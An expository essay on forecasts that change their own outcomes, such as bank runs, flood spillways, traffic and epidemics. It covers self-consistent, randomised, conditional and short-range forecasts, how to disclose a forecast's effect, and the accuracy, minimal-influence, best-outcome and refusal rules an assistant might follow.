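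Any of the three forecasts would be accurate if the assistant announced it. If it says 10%, depositors mostly stay calm and a run has a 10% chance, but if it says 90%, enough of them withdraw to make a run 90% likely. The assistant therefore has to choose among the forecasts on other grounds, such as how much harm each outcome would do.

Accuracy rules out even fewer forecasts than the three crossings suggest. No forecast on this curve is off by more than 8.1 points, and every forecast from 40% to 98% is off by less than 5. An assistant whose forecasts are usually off by five points could announce almost any number in that range and see nothing wrong in its record.

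A forecaster who ignores the choice among stable predictions still ends up with one of them. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that when a system corrects its predictions this way, the one it settles on depends on where it starts and on details of the search. On this curve, starting at 55% leads to a calm bank, while starting at 65% leads to a probable run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable predictions to echo chambers because the outcomes they produce never contradict them.

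Economists ran into the same problem in the 1970s, when they built models in which people's expectations match the model's forecasts. According to *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018), the equations often allowed more than one set of expectations, a possibility already present in Grunberg and Modigliani's approach.

### When the response jumps

The theorem fails if the curve has a jump. For example, suppose a town has an 80% chance of flooding unless officials open a spillway, which cuts the chance to 10%. They open it only if the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 80% therefore lowers the true chance to 10%, but correcting the forecast to 10% keeps the spillway shut and returns the chance to 80%. Further corrections alternate between the two forever. The most accurate forecast is 50%, which is still 30 points too low because the spillway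 stays shut.

In the drawing, the pencil leaves the paper at 50% and passes over the diagonal without touching it. Some critics have argued that real responses usually jump in this way. The cosmologist John Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot be applied to discrete systems such as choices. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's similar view, from 1995, that continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies.

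The curve describes the probability of an event, which can change smoothly even though, as Barrow says, each depositor either withdraws or doesn't. *Fixed points and free will* makes this argument for a single listener. If the probability that the listener acts varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast of that probability will remain correct after the listener hears it. Ten thousand depositors with different breaking points will also produce a nearly smooth curve, because a slightly higher forecast leads only a few more of them to withdraw. Barrow's objection is strongest when one official or committee follows a fixed rule, or when many people's software uses the same threshold.

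Even then, the officials may not apply the rule exactly. Suppose the chance that they act rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%. The curve is now continuous, as the theorem requires, and the self-consistent forecast is 49.4%. However, the curve is too steep to use, with a slope of −7 at that point. If the assistant announces 50.4% instead, the chance of a flood falls to about 42%, so a one-point slip makes the forecast wrong by about eight points.

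In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Randomised forecasts

If no single number works, the forecaster can choose randomly among several. Say the assistant forecasts floods for many towns whose officials all follow the strict 50% rule. It tells a randomly chosen 58% of the towns that their chance of flooding is 50%, and tells the rest 51%. The towns that hear 50% leave their spillways shut and 80% of them flood, while those that hear 51% open their spillways and only 10% flood. Overall, about half the towns flood, which matches the average forecast.

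By the usual definition, these forecasts are badly calibrated, since events given a 50% chance happen 80% of the time. They look accurate only if you group forecasts of 50% and 51% together. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call accuracy in this weaker sense *smooth calibration*. In their example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Both forecasts are far off, but across all 300 days it rains on 90, or 30%.

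Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can always achieve smooth calibration, a weaker guarantee than ordinary calibration, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before deciding what happens. Such an opponent can prevent ordinary calibration by making the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster who randomizes can achieve ordinary calibration, but only if nobody sees the chosen number before acting. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, compare this to a game in which a random strategy stops working once the opponent knows the chosen move. An assistant's users always see the number before they act, so the assistant can guarantee only smooth calibration.

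Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, applies these ideas to forecasts that change their outcomes and drops the 1954 requirement that the response curve be continuous. He shows that a randomised forecaster can pass a large set of tests for systematic error whatever the curve's shape. Each test multiplies the forecast error by a function of the forecast and known facts about the case, then checks that the average product is close to zero. In the cases he works out, these functions must vary continuously with the forecast, so they cannot separate 50% from 50.01%.

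The forecaster does not need to know the response curve in advance. One suitable algorithm, K29, weights its past errors before each forecast, giving more weight to those from similar forecasts, and chooses a number at which the weighted errors cancel out. In the flood example, past forecasts just below the threshold were too low and those just above it were too high, so the algorithm keeps choosing numbers close to 50%. After n rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the n rules from those rounds at random for each new case. Its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many outcomes. The method is therefore feasible for repeated events such as daily traffic, but not for a one-time event such as a bank's failure.

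#### Calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo also shows that this kind of accuracy may be worth little. In his example, the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No forecast is self-consistent, because the probability jumps from above the forecast to below it at 50% without ever equaling it.

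Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%. The event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. By moving the second forecast closer to 50%, the forecaster can get arbitrarily close to passing every continuous test.

Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, because they barely differ from one another. Their average squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast has a larger error. A forecaster who always announced 0% would have an average squared error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

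Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings has to influence outcomes as well as match them. His example also shows that a low error doesn't tell us which outcome to aim for. Always announcing 100% has the same squared error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a bank run, one of these forecasts almost prevents it and the other almost guarantees it.

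#### Splitting a crowd

Randomising works better when many users share one event. In the bridge example, the chance of a jam is 50% if 500 of the 5,000 drivers stay away. Suppose 1,500 drivers ask for a forecast, and 40% of them will avoid the bridge if they hear a number above 50%, while the rest will cross regardless. If the assistant tells them all 51%, 600 stay away and the chance of a jam falls to 31%, but if it tells them all 50%, none stay away and the chance remains 99%. If it instead tells 1,250 of them 51% and the other 250 50%, about 500 stay away and the chance of a jam is close to 50%, so both forecasts are accurate to within about a percentage point.

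The flooded towns don't get this benefit, because one set of officials decides each outcome. Even in the drivers' case there are drawbacks, since chance decides who gets the number that leads some people to take a detour, and the assistant has to know how many people are asking.

### An unknown and moving curve

All these methods except the calibration algorithms assume that the response curve is known. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses that this is a large assumption in the 1954 theorem, because the forecaster must know how people form their expectations, including how far they will believe the forecast. The correct forecast is different for each level of belief. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

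The 48% forecast for the ring road assumes a certain level of trust. If drivers react half as strongly as assumed, announcing 48% lowers the chance of a jam from the 80% baseline to 64% instead of 48%. The self-consistent forecast would then have been 60%.

Mistakes about the curve can also lead an assistant to find the wrong number of self-consistent forecasts. If the true curve for the bank were 2.3 points lower everywhere, the crossings at 60% and 90% would disappear, leaving only one near 7%. If an assistant still announced 90%, a run would follow 87.7% of the time, so the forecast would look good. Estimates of reach and belief are much too rough to detect a difference of 2.3 points, so an assistant can rarely be sure how many self-consistent forecasts exist.

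A forecaster can also learn from outcomes without estimating how they respond to forecasts. Foster and Hart show that if this response is continuous and doesn't change, a forecaster who stays smoothly calibrated against people who see the forecasts must mostly announce numbers that are nearly self-consistent. Another option is a prediction market. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, each trader can move the market's forecast only slightly, so traders do best by reporting the probability they believe, and the market settles near a self-consistent forecast. Neither method ensures that the forecast it reaches is the least harmful one.

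#### Users who learn

Both routes assume that the same forecast always gets the same response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the basic framework of performative prediction also assumes this, although researchers have proposed extensions. But real users remember past forecasts, so drivers who leave early because of a jam warning and find the road clear may ignore the next one. That would flatten the curve and make yesterday's self-consistent forecast wrong.

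This learning is more likely to correct a traffic forecast than a forecast of a bank run, because the effect depends on whether people want to act like others or unlike them. Palacio-Vera models a mix of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. His examples are traffic for hermits and bank runs for trackers. Both groups revise their expectations after a forecast proves wrong. With enough hermits, behaviour settles at a level that doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. Among trackers, behaviour has no fixed level to return to, and the main obstacle to a correct forecast is whether people believe it.

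Slightly wrong forecasts may keep a market from settling when it otherwise would. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964 with a model of farm prices. When the public forecast was perfect, the price swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts until it settled, but when the forecast was imperfect, the price never reached equilibrium.

#### Other forecasters

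People also hear forecasts from newspapers, analysts and other assistants, and these can change which answer is self-consistent. Suppose the bank's depositors react to the average of the assistant's forecast and the press's. The assistant's only self-consistent forecast is then 20% if the press has settled on 30%, and 84% if the press has settled on 80%. There is one solution instead of three because the assistant's forecast now makes up only half of the average, which halves the slope of its response curve and keeps that slope below 1.

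In that case, the press has largely determined how calm the depositors will be, and the assistant can only report the result accurately. But if journalists get their figure by asking the assistant, the average is the assistant's own number, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent again. An assistant would need to know where a published figure came from before treating it as independent.

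## Choosing between a single number, a conditional forecast and a disclosed effect

An assistant that has worked out both the 80% baseline and the 48% self-consistent forecast for the ring road still has to decide what to tell drivers. It could give either number, or separate numbers for what happens if drivers change their plans and if they don't. It could forecast only the period before anyone can react. It could also add a sentence to any of these about the forecast's own effect.

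### Two numbers that look alike

A driver who hears "there is an 80% chance of a jam" cannot tell that the 80% describes a road on which nobody has heard the forecast. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, warn that people can mistake this kind of forecast for a prediction of what will happen after they hear it. On the ring road, a driver who makes this mistake leaves early to avoid a jam that now has only a 25% chance.

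Even when an assistant's answers change the outcome, the baseline forecast suits people who want to know what would happen without a warning, such as a road authority deciding whether to issue one.

The self-consistent number is more useful to someone who must plan around the outcome but can't do much to change it, such as a bus company deciding how many spare buses to run. But it doesn't show how much people's reactions reduce the risk. A driver who hears that the chance of a jam is 48% may see no point in leaving early, even though the chance would be 80% if nobody reacted to the forecast.

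According to the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists face a similar choice. If they predict severe harm, governments may act and prevent it, but if they predict less harm because they expect governments to act, governments may not be worried enough to do so. The post uses this to explain why scientists often sound more alarming in the media than in their papers. That is plausible, but the post gives no data for it, and journalists' preference for alarming quotes could produce the same difference.

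### Separate numbers for separate responses

A conditional forecast gives one probability for each thing people might do, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between the two numbers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this works.

In their epidemic example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. A large outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. As with the spillway, no single number is right, because a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it.

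Now suppose the assistant forecasts a 100% chance of a large outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials compare the two numbers and impose distancing, and few cases follow, as forecast. If they had not imposed distancing, there would have been a large outbreak, also as forecast. The forecast still influences what officials do, but neither number depends on their decision, because each is the chance of an outbreak given a particular decision.

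Boeken and colleagues write F for the forecast, A for the condition (here, whether officials impose distancing) and Y for the outcome. They call the outcome *forecast-invariant*, given the condition, if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that the forecaster announces F. In words, once you know whether officials imposed distancing, knowing what the forecaster announced tells you nothing more about the number of cases. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and if the condition and the outcome have no hidden common cause. The correct conditional forecast is then simply P(Y | A), and the forecaster doesn't need to know the response curve.

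#### A second route to the outcome

The epidemic example assumes that only officials react to the forecast, but an alarming forecast may also keep people at home whatever the officials decide. Say the chance of a large outbreak without a distancing order is 90%, but announcing 90% frightens enough people into staying home to lower it to 60%. Announcing the forecast for "no order" then makes it wrong, just as announcing a single number would.

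This may have happened with COVID-19. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, point out that people in many places reduced their contacts before governments required it, though they call a direct effect of models on individuals more speculative than the effect on policy. How frightening the forecasts are may also affect how cautious people are within an official rule. For example, under a German rule that let a household meet one additional person, someone could see a different friend every night or always the same one.

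Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecast can affect the outcome without going through the condition, knowing only which things can affect which is not enough to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. One may still exist in a particular case. For example, if the outcome under each condition changes continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a set of numbers that remains correct after it is announced. But the forecaster then has to search for those numbers, and conditional forecasts were supposed to make that search unnecessary.

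A condition closer to the outcome is usually better. "If people halve their contacts" covers both official orders and private caution, so the forecast has fewer other ways to change the outcome. But nobody can simply decide to meet this condition. An official can sign an order but can't directly choose how many friends people see, and a single user has even less control. Users may also misread the condition as "if I halve mine", so the assistant should make clear that it is about the whole city.

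#### A hidden common cause

Conditional forecasts can also fail when officials know something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose half of all outbreaks are severe. With distancing, a severe outbreak has a 60% chance of becoming large and a mild one has a 10% chance. Officials can tell which kind they face from unpublished hospital reports. After a calm forecast, they impose distancing only in severe outbreaks, so 60% of the outbreaks with distancing become large. After an alarming forecast, they impose it everywhere, so 35% become large.

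The right number for "with distancing" therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing the officials. The assistant can solve this by adding the hospital reports to the condition and saying 60% for distancing in a severe outbreak and 10% in a mild one. If it can't see the reports, it can ask the official what they show, or give both numbers.

#### Branches nobody takes

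Once officials impose distancing, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. If the assistant put the chance of a large outbreak without distancing at 100% when it was really 30%, officials would have based their decision on a wrong number, and the outcome would not reveal the error. Boeken and colleagues therefore call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the conditions that can occur after it is made, and *counterfactually correct* if it is also right about those that can't.

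If a forecaster wrongly predicts terrible traffic on Route A and all the drivers take Route B, nobody discovers the mistake. This also makes conditional forecasts hard to score, since a forecaster may gain by steering people towards the more predictable route. An assistant should support its number for an unlikely branch with evidence from elsewhere, such as similar cities that didn't impose distancing, and say so when it has none.

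The record of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub suggests that much of a conditional forecast can go unchecked. The Hub combined projections from several research teams, usually for four scenarios at a time, such as high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less transmissible variant. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) evaluated 14 published rounds and found that only 31% of the scenario-weeks (one week of one scenario) were close enough to real events to test the models. In half of the rounds, a variant that the teams had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projections, and none of the scenarios covered it.

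In the weeks that could be used as a test, ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time did so 79% of the time. That is much better than the typical single model's 40%, but the ranges were still overconfident. The scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were sometimes right for the wrong reasons, so a good match between a scenario and events is weaker evidence for a model than it seems.

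#### What the reader has to do

Boeken and colleagues cite the projections of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, as a real example of a conditional forecast. The IPCC projects average global temperatures under various air pollution scenarios. Conditional forecasting suits this case because a temperature projection can influence the climate mainly by changing what people emit, and the scenarios already specify emissions.

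A conditional forecast doesn't tell someone how hot it will be in 2100. They have to judge for themselves which scenario is likely, and that depends partly on how governments respond to the projections. If the assistant adds a probability for each scenario, it is back to giving a single performative forecast. Without those probabilities, it can only show how much difference people's choices make, which is often what a person making the choice needs.

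Separate conditional forecasts can also clear up disagreements. *Predictions about catastrophic risks* suggests that experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ widely partly because some assume strict regulation or heavy spending on safety and others don't. Two experts who differ for this reason might give the same forecast under each assumption.

A conditional forecast also takes more attention to read. Góis and colleagues note that people may ignore a message that is too complex. Two conditions with two possibilities each require four numbers, and three require eight. For most questions, an assistant should probably give only two or three numbers, for the responses that matter most. This choice also influences readers, who are less likely to consider a response that the assistant leaves out.

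### Stopping before people can react

If people cut their contacts today, reported cases keep rising for a while, because those already infected still fall ill and get tested. A forecast of next week's reported cases therefore has little time to change the number it predicts.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 13 teams' forecasts from autumn 2020. The organisers concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because they expected these to be largely unaffected by future changes in public health measures. Beyond two weeks, the models no longer beat a simple baseline for case numbers. On 19 October, for example, several models correctly showed German cases rising, but the curve then flattened, presumably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules.

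Another group chose to publish only short-term forecasts. According to *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*, the group saw no meaningful way to estimate the uncertainty of longer scenarios and found it hard to explain to policy-makers how a prediction differs from a hypothetical "what if".

A short forecast doesn't cover the whole winter, which many people need to know about. They may also extend the trend themselves and read "cases will rise for two weeks" as "cases will rise until Christmas". The assistant should say where its forecast ends and why.

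The safe range of a short-term forecast depends on how fast people can react and how soon their reactions affect the outcome. For an epidemic, it may be a week or two. Depositors can move money from a phone in minutes, so a forecast of a bank run has almost no safe range.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections in which demand for critical care in Britain far exceeded the available beds, even with milder measures. Within days, the government changed its strategy and adopted almost all of the team's recommendations. Infections and deaths then stayed below the team's reference forecast, and critics called the model too pessimistic.

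Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the reference forecast was conditional. The team had published several projections, and its report changed which one the epidemic most closely followed. If the government then imposed strict measures, a death toll far below the projection that assumed no strict measures is not evidence against the model.

The better a warning works, the less necessary it seems afterwards, which commentators often call the prevention paradox. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think that doubts about the Imperial projections may have made the government more reluctant to impose a short lockdown that autumn, when its scientific advisers called for one. There were also many other reasons to avoid a second lockdown.

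Even official definitions can have this problem. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* defines a false positive as a case in which authorities act but the expected harm to health doesn't appear, so a campaign that prevented an outbreak counts as a false alarm. An agency that raised its warning threshold after too many of these "errors" would warn less often because its earlier warnings had worked.

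Conditional forecasts help explain why a predicted outcome didn't happen, if the forecaster records every branch when making the forecast. If a user asks in spring why the hospitals never filled up, the assistant can point to the forecast it gave for the case where people reduced their contacts, which it couldn't do if it had given only a single alarming number.

However, a forecaster who was simply wrong can use "the warning worked" as an excuse. The claim needs separate evidence that people changed their behaviour, such as data on travel or contacts, and that the change was large enough to explain the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Van Basshuysen and colleagues discuss a proposal to judge models on the predicted difference between acting and not acting. That difference is the right quantity for policy, but measuring it still requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

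### Telling people about the effect

An assistant can mention the forecast's effect in any kind of answer, but a vague mention may mislead people. A driver who is told "there is a 48% chance of a jam, though this forecast may influence traffic" may not know that the 48% already allows for reactions. They may then assume that the warning will clear the road and lower the chance further, perhaps to 25%. The assistant would do better to say which way the effect goes and whether the number includes it: "There is a 48% chance of a jam, allowing for drivers who change their plans because of forecasts like this one. If nobody did, it would be about 80%."

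A disclosure is part of the answer, so it can also change how people respond. In the bridge example with a reach of 30%, the plain warning keeps 600 drivers away and the chance of a jam is 31%. If the assistant adds that many people will avoid the bridge, and half of those 600 drivers then decide to cross, the chance of a jam rises to 84%. The assistant therefore has to estimate the response curve for the exact wording it will use, including the disclosure.

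#### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that a forecast may affect its own outcome changes their trust or behaviour. The closest research gave people a prediction about themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants in total. In most of the studies, participants chose between taking only Box B and taking both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed and that their choice couldn't change them, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

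In the largest study, more than 40% of people who wrongly believed an AI had predicted their choice gave up the certain dollar and took only Box B, compared with 15% when a random process had filled the box. In another study, people played five rounds with a system that always predicted they would take both boxes, and 31% still took only Box B in the last round.

Participants were never told that the prediction itself might change people's choices, so the study doesn't test that disclosure. But it is a reason not to expect too much from disclosure, because many participants acted as if their choice could affect the contents even after being clearly told it could not. Naito and Shirado don't consider this necessarily irrational, because someone may reasonably treat their own choice as evidence of what a good predictor foresaw.

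More research exists on admitting ordinary uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,519 people, which found that giving a COVID-19 statistic as a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. Stanford News (2019) reported that adding a best and a worst case to a prediction of sea-level rise increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* reports that also admitting storm surges could cause unpredictable damage undermined this benefit. A disclosure that "your reactions may change this" could resemble either the best and worst cases or the storm-surge warning, depending on whether it comes with numbers, and the sea-level result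 favours including them.

Evidence is mixed on how people react when a forecast is revised. *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling* (McCabe and Donnelly, 2023) reports a 2021 British survey that asked people how they felt when government advice changed because of new evidence. In the online panel, 44% trusted the advice more and 13% trusted it less. But in survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Kreps and Kriner found that playing down uncertainty can raise support for a policy at first, and that later reversals in the projections may weaken this effect or even reduce trust in science. An assistant that expects to revise its number once people react should probably say so at the start.

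People may also hear a disclosure as a request. SPSP's *Our predictions about future events affect people's impressions* describes research in which people sometimes took a forecast as a sign of what the forecaster wanted to happen. For example, "The hospitals will cope if people stay at home" could sound like an instruction to stay at home. Giving the numbers for both choices may reduce this impression, though nobody seems to have tested that either.

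### One question in each form

Suppose many people in a city ask an assistant whether the hospitals will run out of beds this winter. The chance is 70% if people keep meeting as usual and 10% if most of them halve their contacts. Without a forecast, there is a one-in-three chance that most will halve their contacts anyway, perhaps because of the news, so the baseline chance of a shortage is 50%.

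Announcing 50% would raise the chance of cutting back to 60% and lower the chance of a shortage to 34%. Announcing 40% would make cutting back as likely as not, and the chance of a shortage would then be 40%, so this is the self-consistent forecast. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | "There is a 50% chance that the hospitals will run out of beds this winter." |
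| Self-consistent forecast | "There is a 40% chance that the hospitals will run out of beds this winter." |
| Conditional forecast | "If people in the city go on meeting as usual, there is a 70% chance that the hospitals will run out of beds. If most people halve their contacts, it is about 10%." |
| Short-range forecast | "The hospitals will probably still have free beds in ten days. After that, it depends on how much people meet from now on." |
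| Self-consistent forecast with disclosure | "There is a 40% chance of a shortage. This allows for people who will cut back after seeing forecasts like this one. If nobody cut back, it would be about 70%." |

The baseline answer is wrong by 16 percentage points once people hear it. For most residents, the conditional answer is the most useful because it shows how much their behaviour matters as a group. A hospital manager deciding how many temporary nurses to hire needs a single number, but 40% is correct only if residents are also told 40%. If they hear the conditional answer instead, and there is a two-thirds chance that it leads them to cut back, the manager should plan for a 30% chance of a shortage.

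## Deciding whether to report, withhold or steer

In the ring road example, 48% is the only forecast that remains accurate once drivers hear it, and announcing it does little harm, so an assistant can simply give it. The bank example is harder because forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if announced, and the choice among them largely decides whether depositors start a run. For some other events, only one forecast would be accurate once announced, and announcing it would cause the harm.

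An assistant could follow any of four rules in these cases:

1. *The accuracy rule:* give a self-consistent forecast, whatever follows from it.
2. *The minimal-influence rule:* give the answer whose outcome is closest to what would have happened without any forecast from the assistant.
3. *The best-outcome rule:* if several forecasts would be accurate, give the one with the best result.
4. *The refusal rule:* decline to forecast when the stakes and the forecast's effect are both large.

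### Accuracy whatever follows

Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty for forecasts that affect their own outcomes: a forecast should still be accurate after it is announced. If an assistant announces a 10% chance and the true chance then becomes 60%, nobody can use the number to plan. An assistant that follows this standard avoids misleading people in this way and leaves every further decision to them. It also doesn't have to judge which outcomes are good, which nobody has asked it to do for most questions.

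The rule can't choose between the bank's three accurate forecasts, and following it can be ruinous when there is only one. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the bank is already insolvent, in which case a run is 90% likely whatever the assistant says, and that depositors respond as before if the bank is sound. The chance of a run after announcing p is then 0.8f(p) + 0.18, where f is the old response curve. Announcing 10% leads to a 26% chance of a run, announcing 26% leads to 35%, and announcing 35% leads to 42%. Each correction raises the forecast further, towards 90%, which is now the only self-consistent forecast.

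If the assistant says nothing and the depositors of a sound bank stay as calm as they would after hearing 10%, the chance of a run is 26%. Under the accuracy rule, the assistant announces 90% and is right, as Merton's false prophet would be, but it has probably caused a run on a bank that was probably sound.

A small doubt about the bank is enough to produce this result. The calm forecast disappears once the chance of insolvency passes about 9%, although just above that level some lower forecasts are still off by only about a point.

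A defender of the accuracy rule could have the assistant answer a different question, whether the bank is insolvent today. The assistant could report a 20% chance, which stays accurate however people react because the bank's current solvency doesn't depend on what the assistant says. But many depositors who hear that number will withdraw their money, and the run may follow anyway. The assistant would have given an accurate answer, and the depositors who asked first would be safe, at the expense of those who asked later or not at all.

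### Staying close to what silence would bring

The case for minimal influence starts from the number of people an assistant answers. If it steered toward an outcome it wrongly thought best, the mistake would affect every conversation on the subject. An assistant avoids that risk by leaving events roughly as they would have been without its answer. OpenAI (2025) takes a similar view in its public Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In explaining why they should usually stay neutral on moral questions, OpenAI says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

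Oesterheld and colleagues likewise write that a superhuman forecasting system should ideally not think about how to influence the world at all. But a forecaster can have a large influence without thinking about it. On the ring road, such a forecaster would announce the 80% baseline and prevent most jams. Taken literally, the minimal-influence rule requires the assistant to keep the chance of a jam at 80%. To do that, it would have to think carefully about how its announcement affects drivers and then announce about 3%, which is grossly false.

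Limiting the rule to accurate answers excludes false ones, but the assistant may still have to prefer a less useful answer. In the hospital example, the chance of a shortage is 40% after the self-consistent forecast and 30% after the conditional forecast. Because 40% is closer to the 50% baseline, the assistant would have to prefer the self-consistent forecast, even though the conditional forecast gives residents more information and prevents more harm. The same objection applies whenever people use a forecast to avoid something bad.

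It is also hard to know what would happen if an assistant said nothing. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that nobody can observe the "no-model" outcome once a model is in use, so evaluators should compare the model with whatever the organisation did before. They cite a system for reducing pretrial detention, which its evaluators compared with the rule that court services already used. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to that earlier practice is what people would learn from the news, official statements and one another. But as more people rely on assistants, those sources increasingly repeat what assistants have said, so the comparison becomes less meaningful.

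If the assistant may decline to answer, a rule of keeping the outcome as close as possible to what it would have been without an answer always favours declining. Applied strictly, the rule would make the assistant refuse every question where its answer would affect the outcome. It is more useful as a presumption that the assistant should not change the outcome without a good reason.

### Choosing the best of several accurate forecasts

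When several forecasts would each be accurate if reported, it seems better to choose one deliberately than to let the starting point of the search decide. Oesterheld and colleagues would most prefer a system that ignores its influence altogether. Failing that, they want it to pick good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones, "hoping that such fixed points exist".

The assistant can follow this rule without deceiving anyone. Even if depositors know that it always gives the calmest accurate forecast, they have no reason to doubt its forecast of 10%, because the chance of a run is 10% once they have heard that forecast.

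De Unánue and Sobrino go further and argue that people should judge a deployed model by its effects. One of their examples is a system that scores police officers on their risk of serious incidents. It is meant to change how officers and supervisors behave, so an accurate score that changed nothing would be a failure. By that standard, a forecast that prevents a bank run is a success.

They add that whose desired effects count is a political question, which the people with a stake in the result should decide, not technicians. Their theses draw on fifteen years of work for governments and public bodies, where an identifiable institution sets the aims. An assistant that answers strangers has no such institution, so its developer would set the aims by default.

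The best-outcome rule therefore works best where nearly everyone affected would agree on the best outcome. Almost nobody gains when a sound bank suffers a run, so choosing the 10% forecast over the 90% one takes no one's side. But a higher share price helps sellers and hurts buyers, and if two election forecasts would both be accurate but lead to different winners, the assistant would decide the election by choosing one. In cases like these, it should describe both possibilities or decline to give a forecast.

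The rule also encourages wishful thinking, because an assistant looking for the calm forecast has a reason to assume that the bank is sound. If there is a one-in-five chance that the bank is insolvent, announcing a 10% chance of a run leads to a 26% chance of one. People who trusted the forecast would keep their money in the bank, while those who ignored it might withdraw in time. Before using the calm forecast, the assistant should check that it would still be accurate after allowing for realistic doubts about the bank.

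Outsiders would struggle to detect a biased choice because, as Perdomo notes, a forecaster that shapes outcomes can look the same in the data as one that only predicts them well. A developer that uses this rule should therefore record, before the event, which forecasts looked self-consistent and why it chose the one it did.

### A petrol station with enough for everyone

The four rules treat the public as a single group, but people who ask for a forecast may gain from it at the expense of those who don't. Suppose a petrol station has 10,000 litres to last until its next delivery. Its 500 customers normally take 15 litres each, or 7,500 in all, which leaves 2,500 to spare. A customer who hears that petrol may run short takes 40 litres, 25 more than usual, so the station runs out if more than 100 customers, a fifth of the total, hear the warning.

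The table assumes that customers arrive in random order and that the station serves them until the petrol is gone.

| Customers who hear the warning | Litres they all want | Customers who get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 | 0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 125 | 10,625 | 29 |
| 250 | 13,750 | 136 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 250 |

Each customer still does better by hearing the warning. If few others hear it, a customer who fills up only pays for the petrol a little sooner. If many others hear it, a customer with a full tank can wait for the next delivery, while one who comes late may get nothing. "Fill up today, to be safe" is therefore good advice for any single customer, but if everyone gets it, half of them find the pumps empty.

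If more than a fifth of customers ask the assistant, either forecast, "there will be enough" or "it will run dry", would come true if the assistant gave it. The accuracy rule allows either, while the minimal-influence and best-outcome rules favour the first. So far the asker and the other customers want compatible things, since a driver who knows there will be enough doesn't need a full tank.

Now suppose that 125 customers have already heard a warning on the radio. The station will run out of petrol even if the assistant says nothing, so "there will be enough" is false. If the assistant tells the truth to another 125 customers and they fill up too, the number who get nothing rises from 29 to 136. The assistant's warnings only shift petrol to the people who asked, and each extra 25 litres they take would have supplied between one and two ordinary customers.

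A conditional forecast doesn't remove the conflict. The assistant could say that the station will have enough fuel if customers buy as usual but will run out if more than one in five fill up. Both statements are true, but they still give a selfish driver a reason to fill up.

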